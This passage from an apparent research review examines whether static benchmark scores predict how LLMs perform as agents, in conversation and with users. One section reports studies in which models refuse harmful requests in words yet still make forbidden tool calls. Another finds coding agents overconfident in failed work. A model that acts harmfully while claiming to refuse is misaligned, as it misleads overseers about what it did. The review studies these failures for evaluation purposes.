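On SWE-bench Verified, Lasso's predictions barely distinguished better agents from worse ones, but its error was only 2.82 points because the models' scores were so similar. The small error of 2.09 points is therefore weak evidence that static questions predict this benchmark. gu-log's *SWE-bench February Exam Results Are In* (2026) lists the best scores on the same tasks for agents that had only a command line. Eight of the top nine models were among the 14 in the study, and their scores ranged from 70.8% to 76.8%. Guessing the average of the eight for each of them would have given an error of 1.9 points. The scores of all 14 models would vary more, since the list leaves out weaker ones, but the example shows that predictions can have an error of about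 two points without distinguishing between models at all.

Guessing the average score for every model cannot predict their order, but knowing who made each model may predict it well. A June 2026 snapshot of the OpenHands Index on Hugging Face lists the 15 best models by average score on five agentic benchmarks, including the four in the table. The top eight models are all from Anthropic or OpenAI. Ranking all of these two companies' models above the rest, with ties within each group, would give a rank correlation of 0.76 with the actual order. This rule has an unfair advantage because it is easy to invent after seeing the list. Still, the study's average rank correlation of 0.81 would be more convincing if the study had compared it with a prediction based on each model's maker and release date.

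### Picture puzzles as predictors of programming

SWE-bench Verified involves only text and code, but 63 of the 100 questions chosen to predict it came from two benchmarks of visual skill, one made of puzzles and the other of questions about web pages. Few of the 100 questions tested code generation. According to *PACE*, this is because most of the 14 models can already answer the programming questions, so these no longer distinguish between the models, whereas the visual questions do. The maker of a model might also explain the result.

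That explains why programming questions dropped out, but not why models that do well on visual questions should also be good at repairing software. Perhaps both tasks draw on the same general ability. Visual questions might also partly indicate which company made the model, because all seven models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI accept images, while most of the Chinese models, such as DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder, work only with text. In that case, visual questions would help predict how well other models from the same companies repair software, but would fail for an excellent programming model that cannot process images.

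Some of the chosen questions may also predict agent scores only by chance. Suppose that six of the 13 models answer a question correctly, for reasons unrelated to their ability as agents. There are 1,716 ways to choose six models from 13, so the chance that these six are exactly the six best or the six worst agents is 2 in 1,716, or 1 in 858. Among 10,000 such questions, about 12 would appear to be excellent predictors by luck.

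The method's accuracy on the model set aside suggests that the chosen questions carry real information as a group, because flukes would not help to predict that model's agent score. It doesn't show that any single question is meaningful, and the study warns against relying on the weights of individual questions. Using 25 questions gave a rank correlation of 0.83, about the same as using 100, so the questions may mostly measure one broad difference between models rather than many separate skills that agents need.

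### One shared ability, or several

Researchers had already tried to predict agents' scores from a broad difference of this kind. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto proposed observational scaling laws in 2024. Ordinary scaling laws relate a model's performance to the computing power used to train it. Observational ones use published benchmark scores instead, so they can compare models from different developers. The method uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models (the first component), then further sums that account for what remains. According to Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), Ruan and colleagues found that the first component accounted for about 80% of the variation.

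In its simplest form, with a single component $z$, the method predicts the score $y$ on another test with an S-shaped curve:

$$y = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(az+b)}}.$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ are estimated from models whose scores on that test are already known. The curve is flat near 0% and 100% and steepest in the middle, so the same improvement in general ability can raise a score a lot on one test and hardly at all on another. Ruan and colleagues reported that the method could use simpler, non-agent tests to predict GPT-4's performance as an agent.

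The research organisation Epoch AI later repeated the analysis on newer benchmarks, many of them agentic, in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. The first component accounts for about half of the variation in scores, and every benchmark has a positive weight in it, including SWE-bench Verified and GPQA-Diamond. Models that do well on science questions therefore also tend to do well at repairing software. But Epoch AI had to fill in missing scores from those of similar models, which may make models look more consistent across tests than they are.

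The second component was only just larger than chance would produce, but it separates agentic from static tests. High scores on tests of office work and computer use raise it, while high scores on video questions and very hard mathematics lower it. The five models with the highest values were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI, including GPT-5. The obvious explanation is that Anthropic concentrated on agents that write software. If so, a developer's priorities can make a model a better or worse agent than expected from its general ability.

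Epoch AI offers two explanations for the shared component. A single underlying ability may improve performance on everything, or developers may be improving many separate abilities at the same time because customers want them all. Both would produce high correlations today. But under the second explanation, a static score would stop predicting agents' scores as soon as a developer improved the abilities behind one and neglected those behind the other. Researchers do not agree on how many abilities there are. The *ADELE technical blog* notes that one study from 2023 found three and another found one.

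Combining many tests seems to predict agent performance better than using one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (chrisg777) summarises an attempt to predict METR's measurements of how long a task agents can complete. A general score built from many benchmarks accounted for more of the variation than individual benchmarks, which typically accounted for 62%, though the individual comparisons covered at most 13 models. In *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026), agents ran experiments to find out what parts of a neural network represent, and their scores had a rank correlation of 0.80 with a general index of model capability. Both general scores include agentic tests, so these results do not show how well static tests alone would predict agent performance.

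### A forecast for early 2026

Pimpale and colleagues forecast the scores of agents that did not yet exist. They first compared six forecasting methods on static benchmarks, using 38 existing models. They fitted each method to older models and checked it on newer ones. The most accurate method predicted a model's first principal component from its release date, then its score from the component. Its typical error (the root mean square) for the leading models was 8.2 points, compared with 9.5 points for a method that replaced the component with a rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' replies.

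For agents, they chose the Chatbot Arena method because nearly all leading models had ratings. They extended the trend in ratings to future dates, then used the S-shaped curve to convert ratings into agent scores. To fit the curve, they ran 17 models on SWE-bench Verified with a simple scaffold. They also forecast scores with the best scaffolds available, since scaffolds made a big difference at the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with the simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one.

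"Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities" predicted that in January 2026 the leading model would score 54% on SWE-Bench Verified, a software engineering test, with a simple scaffold and 87% with the best one. Using the same approach, it predicted 55% and 66% on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, and 0.73 on RE-Bench, an AI research test where 1 is the expert baseline.

The forecast for simple scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified was far too low. One SWE-bench leaderboard is for agents that have only a command line, and its setup is deliberately not tuned to raise scores. According to gu-log, Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had the best score on that leaderboard in February 2026. It scored 76.8%, 23 points above the forecast.

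The forecast for the best scaffolds seems to have been too high. Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (SWE-Agent Metrics)* lists the same model at 79% with a more elaborate scaffold, 8 points below the forecast. Pimpale and colleagues expected the scaffold to make a 33-point difference, but in these results the difference was about 2 points. This is probably because newer models could do for themselves much of what scaffolds had done for older ones.

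Part of the error could also have come from extending the trend in ratings. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method might underestimate progress because it did not account for the new reasoning models, which reason at length before they answer. The method's typical error was under 10 points on static benchmarks but more than twice that on an agentic one, where the forecast also reached further ahead.

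### Why the studies disagree

As the theory of a shared ability implies, correlations are lower among models that differ less. Suppose that static and agent scores have a correlation $r$ in a wide group of models, and that someone then selects a group in which the spread of static scores is only a fraction $u$ of what it was. If the static score still predicts the agent score in the same way, with the same amount of error, the correlation in the narrower group is

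$$r' = \frac{ur}{\sqrt{1-r^2+u^2r^2}}.$$

For $r = 0.9$ and $u = 1/3$, the new correlation is

$$\frac{0.3}{\sqrt{0.19+0.09}} \approx 0.57.$$

The relationship between the scores is unchanged, but the differences in agent scores that the static score can predict are now a third as large, while the other differences are the same size as before.

Differences in the range of models tested explain part of the contrast between the studies. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and 0.68 even when the two belonged to different categories, such as mathematics and coding. But some of these benchmarks cover a very wide range of models. METR's tests, for example, cover models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, and almost any test would rank those two correctly. Qin and colleagues had six models within two points of one another on MMLU.

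A narrow range also makes other influences on agents' scores more important. In the results Wizwand collected, Claude Sonnet 4.5 beats MiniMax-M2.1 on SWE-bench Verified by 3.6 points in one scaffold and loses by 2 points in another. No static score could predict both results, because only the scaffold differs. When Epoch AI switched its *SWE-bench Verified* evaluation to a better scaffold with new token limits in February 2026, scores rose significantly for models that had not changed.

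Saturation also narrows the range of static scores. Most of the models in Qin and colleagues' study scored between 80 and 90 on MMLU and GSM8K, but their scores on SWE-bench Verified ranged from around 20 to over 60.

All the correlations are uncertain because the samples are small. *PACE* reports a rank correlation of 0.67 for SWE-bench Verified, but with 14 models that is compatible with true values from about 0.2 to 0.9. Much of the apparent contradiction between the studies could therefore be due to chance.

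Chance or training aimed at one kind of test could make the correlation negative, whereas a narrow range and saturation would only weaken a positive one. Qin and colleagues compared base models of similar size and found that GLM-4.5-Air scored 20% higher than Llama 4 Scout on questions about agents' software work. They attribute such differences to training data chosen with agents in mind. Such training need not improve general-knowledge scores, so a model can move up a ranking of agent scores without moving up a ranking of general knowledge.

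The choice of models can make this worse. One of the 12 in the study, Devstral Small, is a small model designed for programming agents, while some of the others are large general-purpose models. If researchers include models notable for either broad knowledge or skill as agents, few models in the sample will be weak at both. The two abilities can then appear negatively correlated even if they are positively correlated among models in general.

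The studies also tested different things. Qin and colleagues tested overall scores on well-known benchmarks, which were not designed to predict agents' performance. *PACE* used the agent scores of 13 models to find the most predictive questions. Both results can be true if static benchmarks contain enough information to predict agents' scores but averaging all their questions hides most of it. A reader who has only a published MMLU score is in the situation Qin and colleagues studied. To predict agents' scores as well as *PACE*, the reader would need each model's answers to individual questions, and agent scores for similar models to fit the weights. The reader would also need to refresh the questions, since developers who knew which ones mattered could train for them.

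### Questions drawn from agents' work

A static benchmark can also include questions directly about the work that agents do. Qin and colleagues wrote 5,982 of them. In some, the model sees the first steps of a successful repair and has to identify the next plan or the exact command to run. In others, it has to find a bug or choose the code change that fixes it, where the wrong answers are changes that failed in testing. The rest cover planning and writing research reports.

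Base models' scores on these questions had a strong positive correlation with the finished models' scores on SWE-bench Verified. The comparison with MMLU isn't entirely fair, because the new test excluded several of the original 12 models, which had no public base version. The bug questions also came from SWE-bench Lite, which is closely related to SWE-bench Verified. But this overlap can't fully explain the correlation, because scores on the questions about research reports also correlated strongly with software repair scores.

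The correlations became stronger when Qin and colleagues removed questions with very long inputs. On questions about the next command in long software repairs, the base version of GLM-4.5 got none right, while the smaller GLM-4.5-Air got 27%. The finished GLM-4.5 was among the best agents at repairing software, so the base version's score of zero probably reflects trouble with the length or format of the questions rather than a lack of ability.

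*AgentVQA* compares models' scores on its multiple-choice questions with their scores as agents in SpatialWorld, where they move through simulated environments and see the results of their actions. Across twelve models, scores on the spatial planning questions had a rank correlation of 0.895 with scores on SpatialWorld's physical tasks. Even allowing for the small number of models, the true correlation is probably above 0.6. AgentVQA as a whole correlated far less with general tests, even though they are also static. A test's subject may therefore matter more than whether the model answers questions or takes actions. Consistent with this, AgentVQA's questions about other kinds of work, such as using websites, had lower correlations with SpatialWorld.

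Turning an agent's work into multiple-choice questions leaves out some valid ways to complete a task. One draft question for AgentVQA asked for the next action to delete a Lyft account on a phone. The expected answer was to tap the Lyft icon, but another option, opening the full list of apps, would also have worked with one extra step. An agent on a real phone could take either route, but a multiple-choice question needs a single correct answer, so the annotators had to repair or remove such questions.

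Qin and colleagues used only successful trajectories, so their next-step questions always start from a history that led to success. Some of their other questions are about how to fix an error that somebody else ran into while installing software. Neither kind tests whether a model can repair its own mistakes.

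## Experiments that test the same model on questions and in interaction

A matched experiment gives the same model the same content twice, once as a complete question and once through a conversation or with tools. This removes most other differences between the tests, so any change in the score beyond chance comes from the change in form. Correlations across models can't show why a static score and an agent score differ, because the two tests usually differ in subject, length and scaffold as well as in form.

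*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) scores models' answers to real patients' medical questions and follow-up questions. GPT-5 averaged 75.2 out of 100 on the opening questions and 59.0 on the first follow-ups. The earlier conversation may have made its answers worse, but the two sets of questions weren't matched for difficulty, so the follow-ups may also have been harder.

Even in a matched experiment, a model can do worse in interaction for several reasons. It may not receive all the information in the full question. A human user may overlook or reject a correct answer. The model may also have the information it needs and still handle the exchange badly. The first and last causes overlap, since a model that lacks a fact could often have asked for it.

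### The same instruction, whole or in pieces

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) splits each of 600 instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces that together contain the same information. The instructions cover six tasks: writing code, writing database queries, writing tool calls, solving school mathematics problems, describing tables and summarising documents. In one mathematics problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long he needs to reach 60. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, and gives the numbers in later messages. Another language model plays the user and reveals at most one piece per turn.

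The researchers ran 15 models ten times on each instruction in each form. Every model did worse on every task when the instruction was split across several messages, by 39% on average. When the same pieces arrived together in one message, the models kept 95% of their original performance, so splitting the instructions had lost little information. The scoring favoured the conversations, because a model could make several attempts and needed only one to be correct.

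Laban and colleagues also tested whether reminders help, using GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on the four tasks that have right and wrong answers.

| How the model received the task | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 86.8% | 93.0% |
| All the pieces in one message | 84.4% | 90.9% |
| One piece per turn | 50.4% | 59.1% |
| One piece per turn, repeating all earlier pieces each time | 61.8% | 65.3% |
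| One piece per turn, then all the pieces again at the end | 66.5% | 76.6% |

In the bottom row, the final message contains everything the model needs, but GPT-4o still scores 14 points lower than when it receives all the pieces at the start. Missing information can't explain this gap, which is nearly half of the total loss, so the earlier conversation must have made the model worse at using the final message. The transcripts suggest that this happened because models proposed full solutions too early, guessed the missing details, and then relied on those guesses.

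In conversation, the models became much less consistent, but their best results fell only a little. Laban and colleagues compared good runs (90th percentile) with bad ones (10th percentile) on the same instruction. Scores in good runs fell by 16%, while the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points. Minimising the randomness in the models' replies nearly removed this gap for GPT-4o on complete instructions, but left a gap of around 30 points in conversation. A static test can therefore give a fair idea of a model's best performance in conversation, but little idea of how often the model will perform that well.

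The models in that experiment date from spring 2025 or earlier. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated it with five models, two of them much newer. The newer two lost less than the others, but still a lot. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points and Grok 4.5 lost 16.4, while GPT-4o lost 19.3 under the same conditions and DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-14B each lost over 20.

To measure the effect of a model's own earlier replies, Li and colleagues replayed the recorded user messages, replaced every reply except the last with "Acknowledged," and had the model write a new final answer. The average score rose by only 2.7 points, but scores rose by 22.3 points on tool calls and fell by 13.3 on code, where earlier drafts were presumably useful. Among tasks with right and wrong answers, 51% of failures became successes and 15% of successes became failures. Replacing the replies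 with filler of the same length worked equally well on a smaller sample, so the benefit did not come from shortening the conversation. For tool calls, at least, much of the loss seems to come from what the model had said earlier. This resembles the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found in long additions.

*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found a similar loss on questions that require combining several facts. Letting the models search for documents improved their answers but did not remove the loss.

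### Exam questions turned into consultations

In these experiments, the user eventually supplies all the information, whereas a doctor has to ask for it. *AgentClinic* (Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues, 2026) turned questions from MedQA, a set of medical licensing exam questions, into simulated consultations in which the model under test plays the doctor. A second model plays the patient and knows only the history and symptoms, a third reports the results of examinations and tests that the doctor orders, and a fourth compares the final diagnosis with the correct one. The doctor has 20 turns to reach a diagnosis.

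Exam scores only weakly predicted scores in the consultations, where some models were less than a tenth as accurate as on the original exam questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet diagnosed 62.1% of cases correctly, GPT-4 51.6%, GPT-4o 34.2% and Llama 3 70B 19%. The models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest.

Part of the loss came from missing information. When Schmidgall and colleagues allowed GPT-4 only 10 turns instead of 20, its accuracy fell from 52% to 25%, but raising the limit to 30 did not help. Accuracy also depended on which model played the patient. GPT-4 scored 52% with a patient played by GPT-4 and 46% with one played by Mixtral, perhaps because the GPT-4 patient gave more detailed answers.

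A model can also fail because it never commits to a diagnosis. In *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks*, Liu, Carrero and colleagues (2026) ran the same consultations with somewhat newer models. Llama 4 scored 51.4% and GPT-4.1 only 1.4%, although GPT-4.1 beat Llama 4 on a separate set of hard medical questions (28.8% against 23.2%). In consultations that included medical images, GPT-4.1 reached the turn limit without giving a diagnosis in more than 93% of cases. Its low scores are therefore a poor measure of its medical knowledge. A scaffold that required a diagnosis on the last turn might have raised them a lot, but the need for one did not show up in a static test.

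Models from 2026 still lose accuracy in most comparisons of this kind. *Hx2Dx* (2026) gives models either a complete medical case or a conversation in which they have to gather the facts. All seven models did significantly worse in conversation, losing between 25 and 37 points. These are the four that did best with the complete case:

| Model | Complete case | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Luna 6 | 83.9% | 47.4% |
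| GLM 5.3 Flash | 79.7% | 54.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.1% | 50.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 74.7% | 38.5% |

*MedRoundsQA* (2026) found that accuracy dropped by 13 to 39 points in conversation, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 falling from 63.5% to 24.7%. The comparison used standardised patient records rather than exam questions, so exam wording can't explain the drop. Collecting more information did not guarantee higher accuracy, although missing information is an obvious possible cause of the drop. Kimi K2.5 had the best accuracy in conversation, at 42%, but collected only 14% of the details on the study's checklist. HuatuoGPT, a medical model, collected 37% and scored 36%. Which questions a model asks and how it uses the answers seem to matter more than how much information it collects.

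Some models even do better in conversation. In *KlinikeBench* (2026), which has 333 diagnostic tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 12.9 points higher when it interviewed the patient than when it received a full intake record of symptoms, medical history and medications. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 34.5 points lower in the interview, and DeepSeek V4 Flash 46.2 points lower. A good interviewer may find out things that the record leaves out, so the two versions may not contain exactly the same information. But all the models were tested on the same two versions, and their results differ by far too much for the format alone to explain.

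Allowing models more steps does not reliably help either. *KlinikeBench* also varied the total steps allowed, counting both messages and tool calls, while keeping a limit of ten turns with the patient. On a strict measure of success, GPT-6 Astra scored 28% with 32 steps, 34% with 45, 32% with 60 and 36% with no limit. Claude Opus 5 stayed between 34% and 40%.

### People asking the questions

In the experiments described so far, language models played the users. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) instead recruited 1,298 UK adults for *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Each participant worked through up to two of ten medical scenarios, which ranged from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. They had to name the conditions they thought relevant and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They were randomly assigned either to consult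 GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they would normally use at home, which was usually a search engine or a trusted website.

When the models received the full scenario directly, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. In conversation with participants, they mentioned one in about 69% of cases. Fewer than 34.5% of the participants' own answers included one, a lower rate than in the group without a chatbot. The rate fell by about 26 points when the models had to work through a conversation, and by at least 34 more between the models' suggestions and the participants' answers.

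Missing information explains some of the loss at the earlier stage. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with an incomplete description, though in seven of those the participant added symptoms later. But the models also handled similar information inconsistently. Two participants described nearly the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain to the model, but one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

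The models contributed to the loss at the later stage by giving participants a difficult choice. They suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these suggestions were correct. Participants had to pick out the correct ones without medical training, and their final answers were barely more precise, at 38.7%.

The models did less well at recommending what to do, even when working alone. They chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. Participants who used them did so less than 44.2% of the time, about as often as the group without a chatbot.

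Bean and colleagues also tested the models on 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions. The scores were largely unrelated to how well participants did. On some topics, a model scored above 80% while participants using it scored below 20%. Language models playing the participants did not reproduce the human results well either. The experiment took place in late 2024, and Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether newer models, which score better on exams, would lead to better results for users.

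In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) had people answer MMLU questions with a chatbot's help. The study used 396 questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, and two 2024 models, GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Participants earned a small bonus for each correct answer.

Part of the difference between the usual MMLU score and the results with users came from the answer format rather than the users. When the models could answer only with a letter, their accuracy differed from that of people using them by 21 points on average. When the models could write freely, as in a real chat, the average difference was 10 points.

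Even the better version predicted users' accuracy on individual questions poorly. The correlation between a model's accuracy and its users' accuracy on the same question was about 0.45. It would have been around 0.9 if the two had differed only because of sampling noise.

To find out where errors came from, Chang and colleagues looked at questions that a model always answered correctly alone but that a user got wrong with its help. In 36% of these conversations, GPT-4o gave the right answer but the user submitted a different one. In 43% it never gave a clear answer, and in 21% it gave a wrong one. Users usually had not copied the question closely, and they often left out something essential. Most of these errors therefore arose before the user had received a correct answer, whereas in the medical experiment more arose afterwards.

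Users working with a model also sometimes reached the correct answer to questions that the models almost always got wrong alone. In nearly half of these cases, the model gave the correct answer during the conversation, presumably because the user had phrased the question more helpfully. In other cases, the user recognised the model's mistake. This happened more often with Llama, which made more mistakes.

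### Refusing in words but not in action

Developers also use fixed sets of requests to test whether models refuse to do harm. But an agent can cause harm through a tool call, regardless of what it writes in its reply. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) uses matching versions of requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. One version is an ordinary chat message, and the others also give the model tools, such as one that changes a student's grade. A program checks the model's tool calls for 20 forbidden actions.

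Five open-weight models each received 384 harmful requests in chat and refused between 44% and 76% of them. When a model had refused a request in chat, the ordinary version of that request with tools still led to an unsafe call in 10% of cases for Command R 7B, 13% for Gemma 3 27B, 23% for Llama 3.1 70B, 29% for Mistral 7B and 52% for Qwen3-14B. False alarms from the program that detects unsafe calls are too rare to explain this, since it flagged only 1.4% to 3.4% of harmless requests. However, the versions with tools also mention specific tools, so the wording changes along with what the model can do. Some of the difference may also be chance, because a model that refuses a request once may not refuse it every time.

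Here the model acts on the request without a human user in between, and the harmful intent is the same in both versions, so the failure comes mainly from how the model handles the request. Gupta and colleagues found that a pattern of internal activity linked to refusal was weaker in four of the five models when tools were available. Restoring the pattern to its level in chat prevented some unsafe tool calls, but mostly by stopping the model from using tools at all.

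*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six of the leading models of February 2026. It measured how often a model that refused a request in its final message had also made a forbidden tool call in the same interaction. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 had made such a call in 79% of the cases where it refused, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 7%. When the prompt told models to check that actions were authorised, the rate ranged from 1% for Claude to 31% for DeepSeek V3.2.

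These figures may overstate how serious the contradiction is. The study scores the message that follows the tool calls, and in most of the harmful scenarios it treats opening a sensitive record as forbidden. So a model that opens a record, sees what it contains and then declines to share it would count as contradicting itself. Opening the record may still violate someone's privacy, but it is less serious than refusing a transfer in words while sending the money. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) also found refusals alongside tool calls when it tested models with public weights on plain harmful requests. Training models to refuse in text sometimes stopped them from making the harmful call too, but it made two of the models stop using tools for harmless requests.

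A low rate of harmful calls can also be misleading if a model rarely uses its tools. With a neutral system prompt, Claude made no forbidden calls in 80% of the harmful scenarios, compared with 21% to 33% for the other models, but it made no tool calls at all in 74% of those scenarios. Among interactions with at least one tool call, only 11% to 24% had no forbidden calls, depending on the model. Claude's advantage would therefore be much smaller for a customer who needs an agent to use its tools.

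### Whether the interactive versions are simply harder

The low conversation scores in the medical experiments are partly to be expected, because a consultation demands more than an exam question. Three physicians who took the same simulated consultations in *AgentClinic* averaged 54%, below Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although the figure is very uncertain with so few people. Low scores in conversation do not show that a model is worse than a doctor would be under the same conditions.

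The argument is less convincing for instructions that come in pieces, because the model doesn't have to discover anything and can wait to answer until it has them all. GPT-4o lost accuracy even when the last message repeated the whole task. The argument also doesn't apply to refusals, since declining to make a tool call takes no more skill than declining in text.

People who deploy an agent need to know how it will do on the harder task. A static score could still help them if models kept the same ranking in interaction or if all their scores fell by about the same amount.

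As in the correlation studies, rankings change least among models that differ a lot. Laban and colleagues tested 13 models on all six tasks, ranging from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models' average scores on whole instructions have a rank correlation of 0.95 with their average scores on instructions given in pieces. On tool calls, the task closest to agents' work, the rank correlation across all 15 models is only 0.54. Nine of these models scored near the maximum on whole instructions, between 94% and 99%, but only between 33% and 72% on instructions in pieces. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 95.4% to 33.3%, and Command A from 98.5% to 72.0%.

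Smaller leads often disappear in interaction. In *Hx2Dx*, GPT Luna 6 ranked first when given complete cases but third in conversation. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Llama 3.3 70B led a Gemma model by 5.1 points on whole questions but only matched it when the questions came in pieces. In *ChatBench*, GPT-4o's lead over Llama 3.1 8B shrank from 25 points when the models worked alone to 5 to 9 points when people used them, so a buyer might no longer think the difference worth the price.

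Li and colleagues found that Grok 4.5 scored highest on whole instructions, while GPT-5.6 Luna lost the fewest points in conversation. They conclude that strong performance on single questions does not imply robustness in conversation. But a buyer cares about the score that remains, and a model with a large enough lead on whole instructions can lose more points and still score higher in conversation.

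Refusal rates in chat can fail to predict which model acts more safely. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-14B refused almost the same share of harmful requests in chat, 76% and 75%. When given tools, Llama made unsafe calls on 29% of the requests and Qwen on 54%.

Subtracting a typical loss from a model's static score predicts its interactive score no better. The two DeepSeek models in *KlinikeBench* scored 63.9% and 64.2% with the full record, but 29.4% and 18.0% in conversation. GPT-5.4 scored higher in conversation than with the full record, so subtracting any loss would have made the prediction worse.

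## Whether confidence that is calibrated on questions stays calibrated in action

An agent that often fails can still be useful if people can tell from its confidence which results to check. Developers mostly use fixed questions to measure how accurate that confidence is. When the same model works as an agent, its confidence may no longer match its success rate, or its actions may not fit the confidence it states.

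### Calibration on questions

In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that large models were roughly calibrated on multiple-choice questions. They measured confidence by the probabilities a model assigned to the answer options. Many later studies instead ask the model to state its confidence as a number, and their results are less reassuring.

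*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models stated an average confidence of 88% across several sets of questions. Their confidence changed too little with difficulty, so they were overconfident on some sets and underconfident on easy ones, such as school science questions. For example, a model that always states 88% is underconfident on a set where it gets 97% right and badly overconfident on one where it gets 50% right.

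Calibration is often poor on harder questions. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) asked models 300 questions from a prediction market, where people bet on future events. Expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.12 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.395 for GPT-5.2 at a very high reasoning setting, although GPT-5.2 was about as accurate as the other models. Every model except Claude Opus 4.5 had a worse Brier score than an uninformed guess.

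Newer models can be poorly calibrated too. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models tried to pick out the answer written by a teenager. Only Claude Fable 5 was more confident when it was right, and the correlation between its confidence and its correctness was 0.12. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 were more confident when they were wrong. This is one unusual task, but it illustrates that a model can be well calibrated on some questions and not on others, even when it isn't acting as an agent.

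### Coding agents' estimates of their own success

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three models 100 software tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which typically require changes to several files. A separate copy of each model estimated the chance of success. Before the attempt, this copy could read the code but not run it. During the attempt, it saw the work so far, and afterwards it could inspect the finished changes. In another version of the test, it had to look for bugs in the finished changes before giving an estimate.

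| | GPT-5.2 Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the attempt | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Average estimate afterwards | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |

All of these estimates were too high except Claude's estimate three quarters of the way through, which was 10 points too low.

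The estimates also barely separated successes from failures. For estimates made afterwards, the AUROC was 0.58 for GPT, 0.55 for Claude and 0.51 for Gemini, where 0.5 is chance. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher, so a company that accepted high-confidence work automatically and had people check the rest would let many failures through.

Seeing the finished work may have made the estimates less informative. In one task, the agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the attempt, the estimated chance of success was 45%, because the agent might not find the setting's exact internal name. After seeing a plausible set of changes, the reviewing copy raised the estimate to 82%, but the changes failed. For all three models, the estimates made before the attempt had a slightly higher AUROC than those made afterwards, although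 with 100 tasks this could be chance.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked ten models to estimate their chance of success after every tool call on SWE-bench Verified. All were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, because their confidence also gradually rose on tasks they went on to fail. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model, became much less overconfident. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

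In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, estimates usually fell during the attempt, though about equally on successful and failed tasks. The results may differ because a separate copy judged the work, whereas Barkan and colleagues asked the agent itself. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models had more confidence in answers presented as their own than in answers presented as the user's. Confidence in some wrong answers was close to 0% when they were presented as the user's but as high as 60% when they were presented as the model's. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that an agent that has already chosen an action tends to justify it. But the two coding studies also used different models and tasks, so this explanation remains untested.

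Some of the overconfidence probably comes from task difficulty rather than from acting as an agent. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang and colleagues had agents answer ordinary benchmark questions using tools. The ECE of the agents' stated confidence was 0.12 on short factual questions, 0.45 on graduate-level science and 0.66 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. The agent software was the same, so the differences came from the questions. Claude Opus 4.5 had an ECE of 0.12 on the prediction-market questions and 0.37 when it reviewed its finished software changes, but its success rate also fell from 69% to 27%, so comparing the two ECEs can't separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of acting.

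### Confidence over a longer interaction

Asking a model a question and then challenging its answer can isolate part of the problem. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with three small models from 2024 in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*. They calculated a separate ECE for the replies at each turn $T$, called ECE@$T$, so that good calibration early in a conversation couldn't hide bad calibration later.

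After one persuasive message from the user, the expected calibration error (ECE) of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 6% to 26% on trivia questions and from 7% to 22% on science questions. The model switched from right answers to wrong ones much more often than the reverse, and it often became more confident when it did. Across three models, three sets of questions and six existing ways of measuring confidence, calibration was worse after the message in 51 of the 54 combinations. However, the messages were designed to mislead, and those from ordinary users may harm calibration less.

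Lin and colleagues, who proved that an agent can be calibrated on each step but not on the whole task, also asked agents at every step for the probability that they would complete the whole task. In one test, agents looked up articles to answer 300 questions, with a limit of six steps. Qwen2.5-32B was underconfident by 17 points at step one and overconfident by 32 points at step six.

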